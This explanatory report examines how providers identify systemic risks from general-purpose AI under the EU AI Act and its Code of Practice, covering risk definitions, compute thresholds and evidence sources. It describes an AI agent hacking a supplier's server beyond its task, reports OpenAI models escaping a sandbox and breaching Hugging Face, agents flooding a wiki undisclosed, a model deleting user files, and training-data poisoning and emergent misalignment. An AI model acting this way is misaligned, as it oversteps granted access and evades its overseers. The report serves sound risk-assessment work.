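# Identifying systemic risks from general-purpose AI: outside evidence, capability tests and stakeholder input

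## What does it mean to identify a systemic risk from a general-purpose AI model?

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many different kinds of work competently, such as drafting a letter, translating a contract or writing a program, and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, defines the term similarly. Its list of definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The company or body that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider.

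Because a general-purpose model is a component of many products, a fault in it can affect all of them. Suppose that one model runs a bank's customer chat, a hospital's note-taking tool and a coding assistant with ten thousand users. A wording that gets past the model's refusals in one of these products will probably work in the others, unless the bank or the hospital has added filters of its own. The provider can also run thousands of instances at once, so whatever the model can do for one person it can do for a great many at the same time. Its faults are harder to anticipate than those of a car part used in many vehicles. The part has one job, so engineers can list the ways in which it fails, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model.

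Under the AI Act, a risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Roughly, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Risk identification means deciding which harms a model may cause and how, before anyone estimates their probability or severity. Later steps can correct an exaggerated risk but do little about an omitted one, because a risk that nobody listed gets no dedicated test and no safeguard, and may be discovered only when something goes wrong.

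The most detailed public procedure for this work is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on 10 July 2025 and has been confirmed as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Providers may comply by other routes, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, but the Act binds them either way, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

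### Four steps and a way back

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, sets out a full assessment in this order:

1. Identification. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, examines their characteristics and decides which of them are systemic. To these it adds four specified risks that every signatory must assess (CBRN weapons, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation). For each risk on the final list it writes risk scenarios, which are described paths from the model to a harm.
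2. Analysis. The provider gathers outside information about each risk, tests the model, works out the paths to harm in more detail and estimates probability and severity.
3. Acceptance. The provider compares the results with criteria that it has already defined. These are usually risk tiers, measurable levels of capability that trigger a decision or a safeguard.
4. Mitigation. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and starts again at identification.

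Signatories complete the full process at least once before a model reaches the market. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when a new group of users gets access.

When a risk measurement comes out badly, the provider returns to identification rather than just repeating the measurement, because a safeguard added in response changes what is being assessed. For example, a provider worried about intruders might restrict a model's hacking-related functions to vetted security firms. This blocks intruders' direct access but makes a vetted firm's login worth stealing. Repeating the old capability test would not reveal this new risk, but a fresh look at the scenarios might.

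CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to tolerate, but that fixing the criteria beforehand stops them from relaxing their tolerance as a release approaches. The protection is weaker for risk identification. Every signatory must include the four specified risks, but each provider judges which other risks to list, and any it leaves out are never assessed against the acceptance criteria.

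The steps also overlap. Testing is formally part of analysis, but the Code defines a model evaluation (any test of a model) as a technique for every stage of the assessment, and it requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Such testing would be of little use if its results could not add a risk to the list. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise argues that identification under the Code is not a purely abstract exercise, because providers must bring out what their models can do in practice. It is therefore better to think of the list of risks as open to additions throughout the assessment.

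### Capability, propensity and affordance

A risk scenario has to explain why a harm could happen, so the Code groups possible sources of risk under a few headings, including model capabilities. A capability is something a model can do when someone gets the best results they can from it, such as finding flaws in software or planning over long periods. Evaluators have to infer capabilities from behaviour, which can mislead them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested.

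A propensity is what a model tends to do. The Code's examples include making up information, discriminatory bias and harmful resistance to changes to the model's goals.

An affordance is something a model's setting allows it to do. Examples in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) include accessing the internet, running code and prompting other AI systems. The playbook describes capability as a ceiling, and affordances as one factor in how close a system gets to that ceiling in a given setting. The Code groups affordances with other facts about a model's surroundings, such as how many users it has, how much human oversight there is and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails.

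An ordinary office task can involve all three. Suppose that a firm asks an AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, to finish a sales report by five o'clock. Some of the figures are on a supplier's server, which the agent can reach through a network connection the firm has given it, but its login fails. The model is skilled at finding software flaws and finds one in the login page. It also has a tendency to pursue tasks too far, so it uses the flaw to break into the server, which nobody asked it to do, instead of stopping to ask. The agent would have stayed locked out without the skill, reported the problem if it had a stronger tendency to stop and ask, and been unable to reach the server without the connection. A provider that tested only for hacking skill would have missed the other two factors, and one that looked only at the customer's request would have missed the risk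 altogether.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported a similar real case, in which OpenAI said its models had escaped a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software safely) and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models apparently did whatever it took to reach their goal.

Capability and propensity also behave differently as quantities, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

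P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale of some tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the hill-shaped curve so that its peak reaches 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than someone in between, who takes the chance of $30. If too much of a tendency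 can never hurt, U goes to infinity and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

The researchers pushed six families of language models towards either end of four such scales: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The tendencies they estimated on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone, which is a good reason to distinguish between them when looking for risks. The study is weaker evidence that anyone can already measure the tendencies that matter most here, because the researchers induced these mild traits themselves and used deliberately easy multiple-choice questions so that ability would not interfere. It is still unclear whether a score for a trait such as power-seeking would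 predict behaviour in real use equally well. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds further traits to the method and cites the Code as one reason for measuring propensities.

### Where the entries on the list come from

Providers can gather some evidence before they test the model. The Code calls this model-independent information, meaning that it is not tied to one model and can inform the assessment of several. It comes from scientific literature, databases of past incidents, market analyses of what competing models can do, and forecasts of general trends such as the growth of computing power. Fadilpašić's report, for example, is useful even to a provider whose models were not involved in the incident, because it shows that an escape from a test environment can lead to a break-in at another company. Gathering such evidence requires few resources and can start early, but the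 evidence lags behind the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, warns that capabilities grow rapidly while evidence about risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess.

Model evaluations provide evidence about a particular model. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded the tasks without removing the harm and simulated different settings of use. When they counted each model's worst results instead of its average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The worst case is usually more informative for identifying risks, since a model that behaves badly in only one setting can still cause harm. However, because the benchmarks were sorted under four known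 risks, they are unlikely to reveal a fifth.

The remaining source is people: specialists who know how an attack or an accident unfolds, users who see what a product does day to day, and groups who bear the effects without having chosen the product. The Code classes expert interviews and panels, surveys and community consultations as model-independent information, along with web searches and literature reviews. But while a literature review collects what has already been written, a panel produces new judgements, which depend on who takes part, how the organiser puts the question and whether the members hear one another's answers. People's views can also be about a particular model, and the Code lists end-user feedback and regular dialogue with affected groups among the ways to monitor a model after its release. Expert and public judgement therefore need their own methods and checks.

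### Finding enough without finding everything

An identification method should at least catch the risks that specialists already know about. Yet in mid-2025 CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A compulsory list, such as the four specified risks, deals with much of this problem.

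Any list of risks from a general-purpose model will omit some that its drafters did not foresee. To find these, the Code relies on broader searches. Signatories start from five wide types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and draw on examples such as major accidents, economic security and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. They should also extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research to identify risks before harm occurs.

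An assessor with a list of two hundred risks, however, would examine all of them badly. The Code names 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other circumstances as possible sources of risk, and it does not treat the lists as complete. Taking one item from each gives 1,820 combinations, even without considering who would be harmed. Most of these lead to no harm or only minor harm. But each risk a provider identifies needs its own scenarios, tests and estimate, and the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most kinds of testing.

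Assessors therefore have to remove some risks from the list before anyone has measured them, even though calling a risk trivial already means judging its size. The Code uses a rough screen based on features an assessor can judge without a number, such as whether the harm would spread faster than people could respond, whether they could reverse it, and whether a few people could set it off. This seems sensible, though the company that applies the screen would also have to pay for examining whatever passes through it. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their assessments and be ready to show them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, so the office can at least ask why a risk was removed.

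## How is a systemic risk told apart from other harms?

Whether a risk stays on a provider's list depends on Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines systemic risk. The definition has three parts, and the Code treats each as an essential characteristic:

- Specificity: the risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
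- Market impact: the risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- Spread: the impact can propagate at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Specificity causes most of the trouble, because older and weaker models can do a lot of damage too.

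### The procedure in the Code

Measure 2.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, turns this definition into a procedure. The provider compiles its first list from the five broad types of risk. It must draw on examples that include failures of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. It also takes into account model-independent information, what it knows about its own and similar models (including near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If the AI Office warns of a risk the provider overlooked, the provider therefore has to consider it.

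Next, the provider analyses the possible sources and nature of each risk. The possible sources are the capabilities, propensities and affordances described above. The Code adds six contributing characteristics to the three essential ones for analysing the nature of a risk. A risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or involve a few actors or events causing disproportionate harm.

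The provider uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic. The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one carries. In doubtful cases, signatories are to interpret the lists in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition. This leaves providers a lot of discretion, so two careful providers with similar models could identify different systemic risks.

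Finally, the provider adds the four specified risks, whatever its own analysis concluded:

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for example by making a weapon much easier to develop or much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
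- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The provider must also define risk tiers later for a specified risk, but for other systemic risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

### Two candidates

Cyber offence is a clear case of a systemic risk, though it is on the compulsory list anyway. A hypothetical risk for comparison is that thousands of employers screen job applications with products built on one model, which scores applicants from some ethnic groups slightly too low. The contributing characteristics apply to the two risks roughly as follows.

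| Contributing characteristic | Large-scale cyber offence | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Yes. More skilled models find more flaws. | Disputed. |
| Grows with reach | Partly. One capable attacker may be enough. | Yes. More employers means more rejected applicants. |
| Materialises fast | Yes. An automated attack can take hours. | Partly. One update can change many decisions, but the harm builds up over months. |
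| Sets off other risks | Yes. A power cut can stop hospitals and payments. | Partly. Someone without a job may also lose access to credit and housing. |
| Hard to reverse | Often. A firm can restore its systems but cannot take back stolen data. | Often. Correcting the model does not give anyone back a lost career. |
| A few actors or events suffice | Yes. | Partly. One provider's training choices can affect everyone, though nobody need intend it. |

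Cyber offence also has the three essential characteristics. An older model can draft a scam email, but breaking into a well-defended system takes the kind of skill and persistence that OpenAI's models showed at Hugging Face. An attack on a payment network would affect the EU market, and the same skill would be available in every product built on the model that lacks its own safeguards.

Discrimination spreads just as easily, since every hiring tool built on a model can inherit its bias. Showing that discrimination affects the market takes more argument. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that biased hiring keeps employers from the best candidates and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. They would prefer not to rely on economic effects, because discrimination violates human dignity even when those effects are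 small or diffuse. They propose reading "Union market" as a market constituted by law, with fundamental rights among its foundations, so that a large enough violation of rights would count as market impact by itself.

Specificity is harder still, and the answer depends on what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- A risk is specific if the whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also give some help with cyber-attacks or disinformation.
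- A risk is specific if its level, the combination of probability and severity, is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- A risk is specific if it arises from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. Writing text would be enough, so nearly any large-scale harm could qualify.

The paper favors a more open formulation but concludes that the reading based on risk level prevails, because it fits the Act's definition of risk and because the Commission's guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities are more than the ordinary ability to generate text or images.

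This reading can give odd results. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 30 of every 1,000 qualified applicants from a minority and the newest model wrongly rejects 25. If a million such people apply, the newest model wrongly rejects 25,000 of them, yet the risk is not systemic because the older model is worse. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, are a real example of the same problem. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the logic still holds. The more a fault shrinks as models improve, the harder it is to call it specific to the best ones. The remaining argument for calling hallucinations specific to advanced models is that these models make their errors more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them.

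The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some studies in the review found that larger models with further training show less explicit bias, while another found that implicit bias seems to increase with size in two families of models. The review still concludes that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more. I do not think this quite works as an argument about specificity. Wide use is a fact about the market, and a cheap older model may well be used in more hiring tools than an expensive new one. The Act already covers reach under market impact.

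A provider has to consider discrimination, because the Code lists non-discrimination among its example risks and discriminatory bias among its propensities. But the provider can then decide that the evidence for specificity is too weak.

### What the term means in finance

Hacker and colleagues' deeper objection is that the Act has tied the term to the wrong thing. Systemic risk became a central idea in the study of banking. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, concerns "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its individual parts. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off failures elsewhere. Even a small, old-fashioned bank could be dangerous because of its connections to other banks and the fear its collapse caused. By analogy, a mediocre model could be a systemic risk if enough institutions depend on it.

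Four dimensions of systemic risk can be drawn from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The harm is large in scale and scope. It is collective, so it can exceed the sum of what individuals suffer, as when people stop trusting evidence in court. It may be irreversible. It also arises in a complex system, where failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. The four dimensions do not include how advanced the technology is.

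They then describe four levels at which AI can create such a risk:

1. A single model. Hundreds of products depend on it, and one fault affects them all.
2. Several models. They share training data or design and fail in the same way at the same time, for example when trading systems all sell at once.
3. A model and a platform. The platform amplifies what the model produces. The authors' example is Grok, which generated non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X.
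4. A model and an institution. A police force relies on predictions that reflect past bias, sends more patrols to the same districts and so entrenches the pattern.

This account is closer to the Code than it first seems, since the Code counts cascades and irreversibility among its contributing characteristics and the legal definition includes scale. The two conflict mainly over specificity. The Code also leaves a practical gap where several models interact. It lists interactions and collusion between AI systems as sources of risk, but each provider assesses its own model, and none can see how all the trading systems in a market will behave together.

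According to the paper, whether a risk counts as systemic can also change over time. When a better model comes out, last year's model may no longer be among the most advanced, and its risks may then stop being systemic even though its users and faults have not changed.

### The case for a narrow definition

In a statement published with the text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk. The duties make sense for providers of that kind. For each systemic risk, a provider normally has to run its own tests, arrange independent outside evaluations, and give the evaluators enough time, computing power and access to the model, which a small firm with a mid-range model could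 hardly do for a dozen risks.

A second argument concerns what a provider can change. If older models that anyone can download already create a risk, safeguards on a new model of the same strength do little to reduce it. Safeguards achieve most where a new model adds danger, and under the reading based on risk level, the question is whether it does.

Other rules cover some of what the narrow definition leaves out. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, explicitly including discrimination. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. But Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act does not cover models outside platforms, and that many ordinary chatbot uses are not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

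These critics accept much of the case for a limited scope. A legislator may want to spare small firms, set a clear line or concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest. The critics object that the Act presents this policy choice as a fact about risk. They would define systemic risk broadly and then list separately which models the duties apply to. This seems right to me. Their approach need not extend the duties to any new provider, but it would make it much harder for the companies already covered to leave discrimination off their lists of systemic risks.

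### Other definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last group covers only the effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy, and its two examples are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices. The report classes cyber-attacks, manipulation and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, so none of the Code's four specified risks is systemic in the report's sense. The AI Act uses the word differently, as the report mentions in a footnote, so anyone comparing lists of "systemic risks" needs to check which meaning applies.

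California avoided the word. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which became law in September 2025, concerns "catastrophic risk" and sets a threshold of harm. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a frontier model must contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

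- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes some risks, including those from information people can find in much the same form without an AI model.

The Californian definition clearly excludes discrimination, because a million unfair rejections are not a single incident and discrimination is not on the list of conduct. Cyber offence is harder to classify. If a criminal group directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does, because there is some human oversight. The Code would cover it, because its definition of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious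 actors. The Californian definition also does not cover large-scale manipulation of voters. To apply its numerical threshold, an assessor must still forecast whether an incident that has never happened would injure 40 people or 60.

The Californian legislature was more candid about scope than the EU's, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

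### Training compute as a stand-in

A regulator needs to know which providers must do all this before anyone has assessed their models. The AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such an operation is one step of arithmetic, for example multiplying two numbers. As a rule of thumb,

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

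where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and is just over the line.

Training compute is an attractive measure because a company can work it out before training starts. But it measures what went into a model, and the legal test is what the model can do. Hacker and colleagues add that even high-impact capabilities should not settle the classification, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk.

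As spending on training rises, a fixed compute threshold captures more models that are far from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. That number is hard to reconcile with a Code written for 5 to 15 providers, even if each provider has several models. The chairs urge the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than compute.

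The EU's compute threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. On a fixed compute budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. Their largest compute budget was only a millionth of the EU threshold, so I would not apply the exact figure to frontier models, but efficiency is clearly rising.

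Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes that later training, so most of the year's Claude models would fall below California's threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them, though Anthropic has not said how far below 10²⁶ they were.

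Training compute is still useful as a rough filter. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations will usually be far more capable than a contemporary trained with 10²³. Training compute is less useful for telling which of two strong models is more dangerous. It also leaves out the computing power used when a model runs. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents' measured capability changed when testers let them use more computing power.

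Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss would capture gains from better data and design. But it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science.

Missing a dangerous model seems worse than including a model unnecessarily, because the provider of a model below the threshold need not carry out a systemic risk assessment at all, unless the model qualifies by another route. A provider whose model is included unnecessarily loses time and money but can contest the presumption.

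### ESM3: a dangerous specialist?

All of this assumes that the model is general-purpose, and ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, may not be. A user gives it part of a description of a protein, such as some of its amino acids, its shape or its intended function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. This helps researchers design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a toxin. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The two larger ones are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

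*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM3's abilities with a seven-step chain from the intention to attack to the release of a biological agent. It judges that ESM3 could make four steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. Small improvements at several steps can together make a successful attack much more likely. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, the whole attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 70% at four of them would increase this to about 3%, nearly four times as much.

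Those percentages are only illustrative, and the judgements behind them are uncertain too. Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps from ESM3's documentation, without running any experiments, and their chain covers the difficulty of getting materials and a laboratory in a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. A risk assessment is meant to reduce this kind of uncertainty, but it is doubtful whether the Act requires one here.

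The obstacle is the phrase "significant generality", which the Act does not define. One of its recitals suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by a suitable method. Even the smallest ESM3 model meets that description. But the Commission's guidelines set an indicative test of more than 10²³ training operations plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, which is above the threshold. However, the model generates proteins, and "language" in the guidelines appears to mean human language. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, count related models such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt them to many tasks within biology.

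ESM3 is also below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the Commission can still designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, which Annex XIII of the Act lists. The annex includes biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, so its drafters evidently had models like ESM3 in mind. The guidelines are the bigger problem, because they would exclude most of these models before the annex could apply.

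Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality", and preferably revise its guidelines as well. It could do both without new legislation, since the guidelines are not binding. Amending the Act to cover dangerous specialist models even if they are not general-purpose would be more robust but slower. Any of these steps would come late for the smallest version of ESM3, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

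Signatories of the Code may have to consider ESM3 whatever its legal status, because the Code lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk. If a provider's chatbot can run ESM3 and explain the results to someone with little training in biology, that combination belongs in the provider's assessment of CBRN risk.

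## What can be learned without testing the model?

The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists six ways to gather model-independent information without asking experts or the public: literature reviews, web searches, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident records and forecasts. Signatories decide how broadly and deeply to search for each risk. The Code requires them to use this information when designing their model evaluations.

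### Reading the literature

A literature review lists possible harms and their suspected causes from published research. It suits slow, diffuse risks such as rising inequality or declining trust in institutions, because testing a single model would reveal little about them.

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) carried out such a review in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, using the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They searched three academic databases for documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase for large-scale harm, such as "catastrophic risk", "structural harm" or "societal impact". In a trial, about 25% of the titles from this search were relevant, compared with 13% from a looser search that did not require exact phrases. The full search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and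 abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. That left 112 documents to check more thoroughly, of which they kept 86.

They used these to identify 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk. One is "algorithmic monoculture", where so many people rely on the same few models that one failure affects them all. Another is the difficulty of noticing harm that builds up slowly.

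The list is most useful for adding risks, such as those to the environment and from the concentration of power, that a provider would probably never consider if it started from the Code's four specified risks alone. But the categories are only candidates. Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, and many of the documents were not peer-reviewed, so a category could be based on careful measurement or on speculation. The categories also differ in kind. "Governance", for example, refers to the failure of rules to keep up with AI, which is less a harm than a reason why other harms go unchecked.

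The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combines existing lists of AI risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks and classifies them by cause and by subject. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The subject scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "False or misleading information". A provider can use the causal scheme to look for gaps in its own list. For instance, if every entry involves a criminal misusing a finished model, the provider has overlooked accidents and anything that could go wrong during development.

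Pooling lists helps. MIT researchers compared the frameworks in an early version of the repository and found that even the most thorough one omitted about 30% of the risks in the whole collection, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory.

However, pooling cannot supply a risk that none of the authors thought of. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of a later update, mentions a new subdomain for risks from interacting AI agents, which reflected recent research. Agents could interact before then, but the subdomain was added only after enough people had written about the subject. Uuk and colleagues' search is similarly circular. They took their search terms partly from the AI Act's own examples and partly from a handful of papers they already knew, so, as they acknowledge, they could easily have missed a paper that described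 a large-scale harm in other words. Repetition is also weak evidence, because people who write risk frameworks read one another's work, and ten entries may all repeat the same original concern.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning that taxonomies can look misleadingly complete without empirical data behind them. It is probably better for a provider to draw up its own list of risks first and then check it against a catalogue, because a team that starts from the catalogue may stop when it reaches the end.

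### Web searches and rival models

Web searches of sources such as forums, software repositories, news reports and public logs can reveal examples of what people and AI agents are doing that have not reached the literature. This method suits risks that leave public traces, such as cyber offence and organised manipulation.

A case from September 2026 shows how much outsiders can find. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers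 could recover the posts because the agents wrote on a public site that kept its history. An agent that only copied private files would have left outsiders much less evidence.

In a market analysis, the provider studies what competing models can do, using published test results, technical documentation and its own experience with the products. It learns what a model of the same class can probably do and what help is already available to people who want to cause harm. If several rivals' models can find serious flaws in banking software, a provider training a model of similar strength should list that risk without waiting for its own test results.

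A market analysis can also change a provider's duties. The Code's security commitment, which aims to prevent theft and unauthorised access, does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A signatory may also have to update its own report to the AI Office after a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", so it has to know which models are similar.

Market analysis works best for risks that grow with capability. It is much less informative about propensities, since two models with the same coding score may react differently when a website refuses them access. It also misses the strongest models that rivals keep for internal use.

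### Reviewing the training data

Reviewers of training data check the text, images and other material that a model learns from for signs of tampering or poisoning, in which someone plants examples to make the model misbehave. They can also look for bias and dangerous technical material. The method is an odd item on the Code's list because a dataset usually belongs to a particular model or family of models. But it lets a provider find a problem before paying for training.

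The main difficulty is volume. Six trillion tokens are roughly 4.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 34,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Reviewers therefore rely on samples and on software that searches for known problems.

A dataset can cause harm unrelated to its subject. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) summarises OpenAI's research on this in *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (OECD, 2025). The researchers found that flawed training data could give a model a harmful "persona", an effect known as emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour spreads beyond the flawed examples. A reviewer who searches only for dangerous subjects could therefore approve data that makes a model dangerous. The researchers also found internal features linked to toxic outputs, and ways to detect and reverse the behaviour,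 but they needed a trained model to do so.

### Incident databases

An incident record describes a harm that has already happened, so nobody has to argue that it is possible. A good one also gives the chain of events, which a provider can turn into a risk scenario. Incident records suit harms that are frequent and visible.

The OECD runs one of the largest collections, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which harm is plausible but has not occurred. An entry from July 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), is an incident because users lost data. An earlier entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (OECD, 2025), is a hazard because it concerns a company's warning about future models. In the entry on deleted files, the monitor labels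 the summary and the reasoning behind the classification as AI-generated. That reasoning relies on a news article, so a journalist's mistake can easily end up in the database.

The AI Incident Database is a separate public collection that relies on voluntary reports. Globaia, which keeps its own small selection of AI incidents, reports over 14,000 entries in the OECD monitor and over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database. Little can be inferred from the difference about how often AI causes harm, because the two collections have different rules for what to include.

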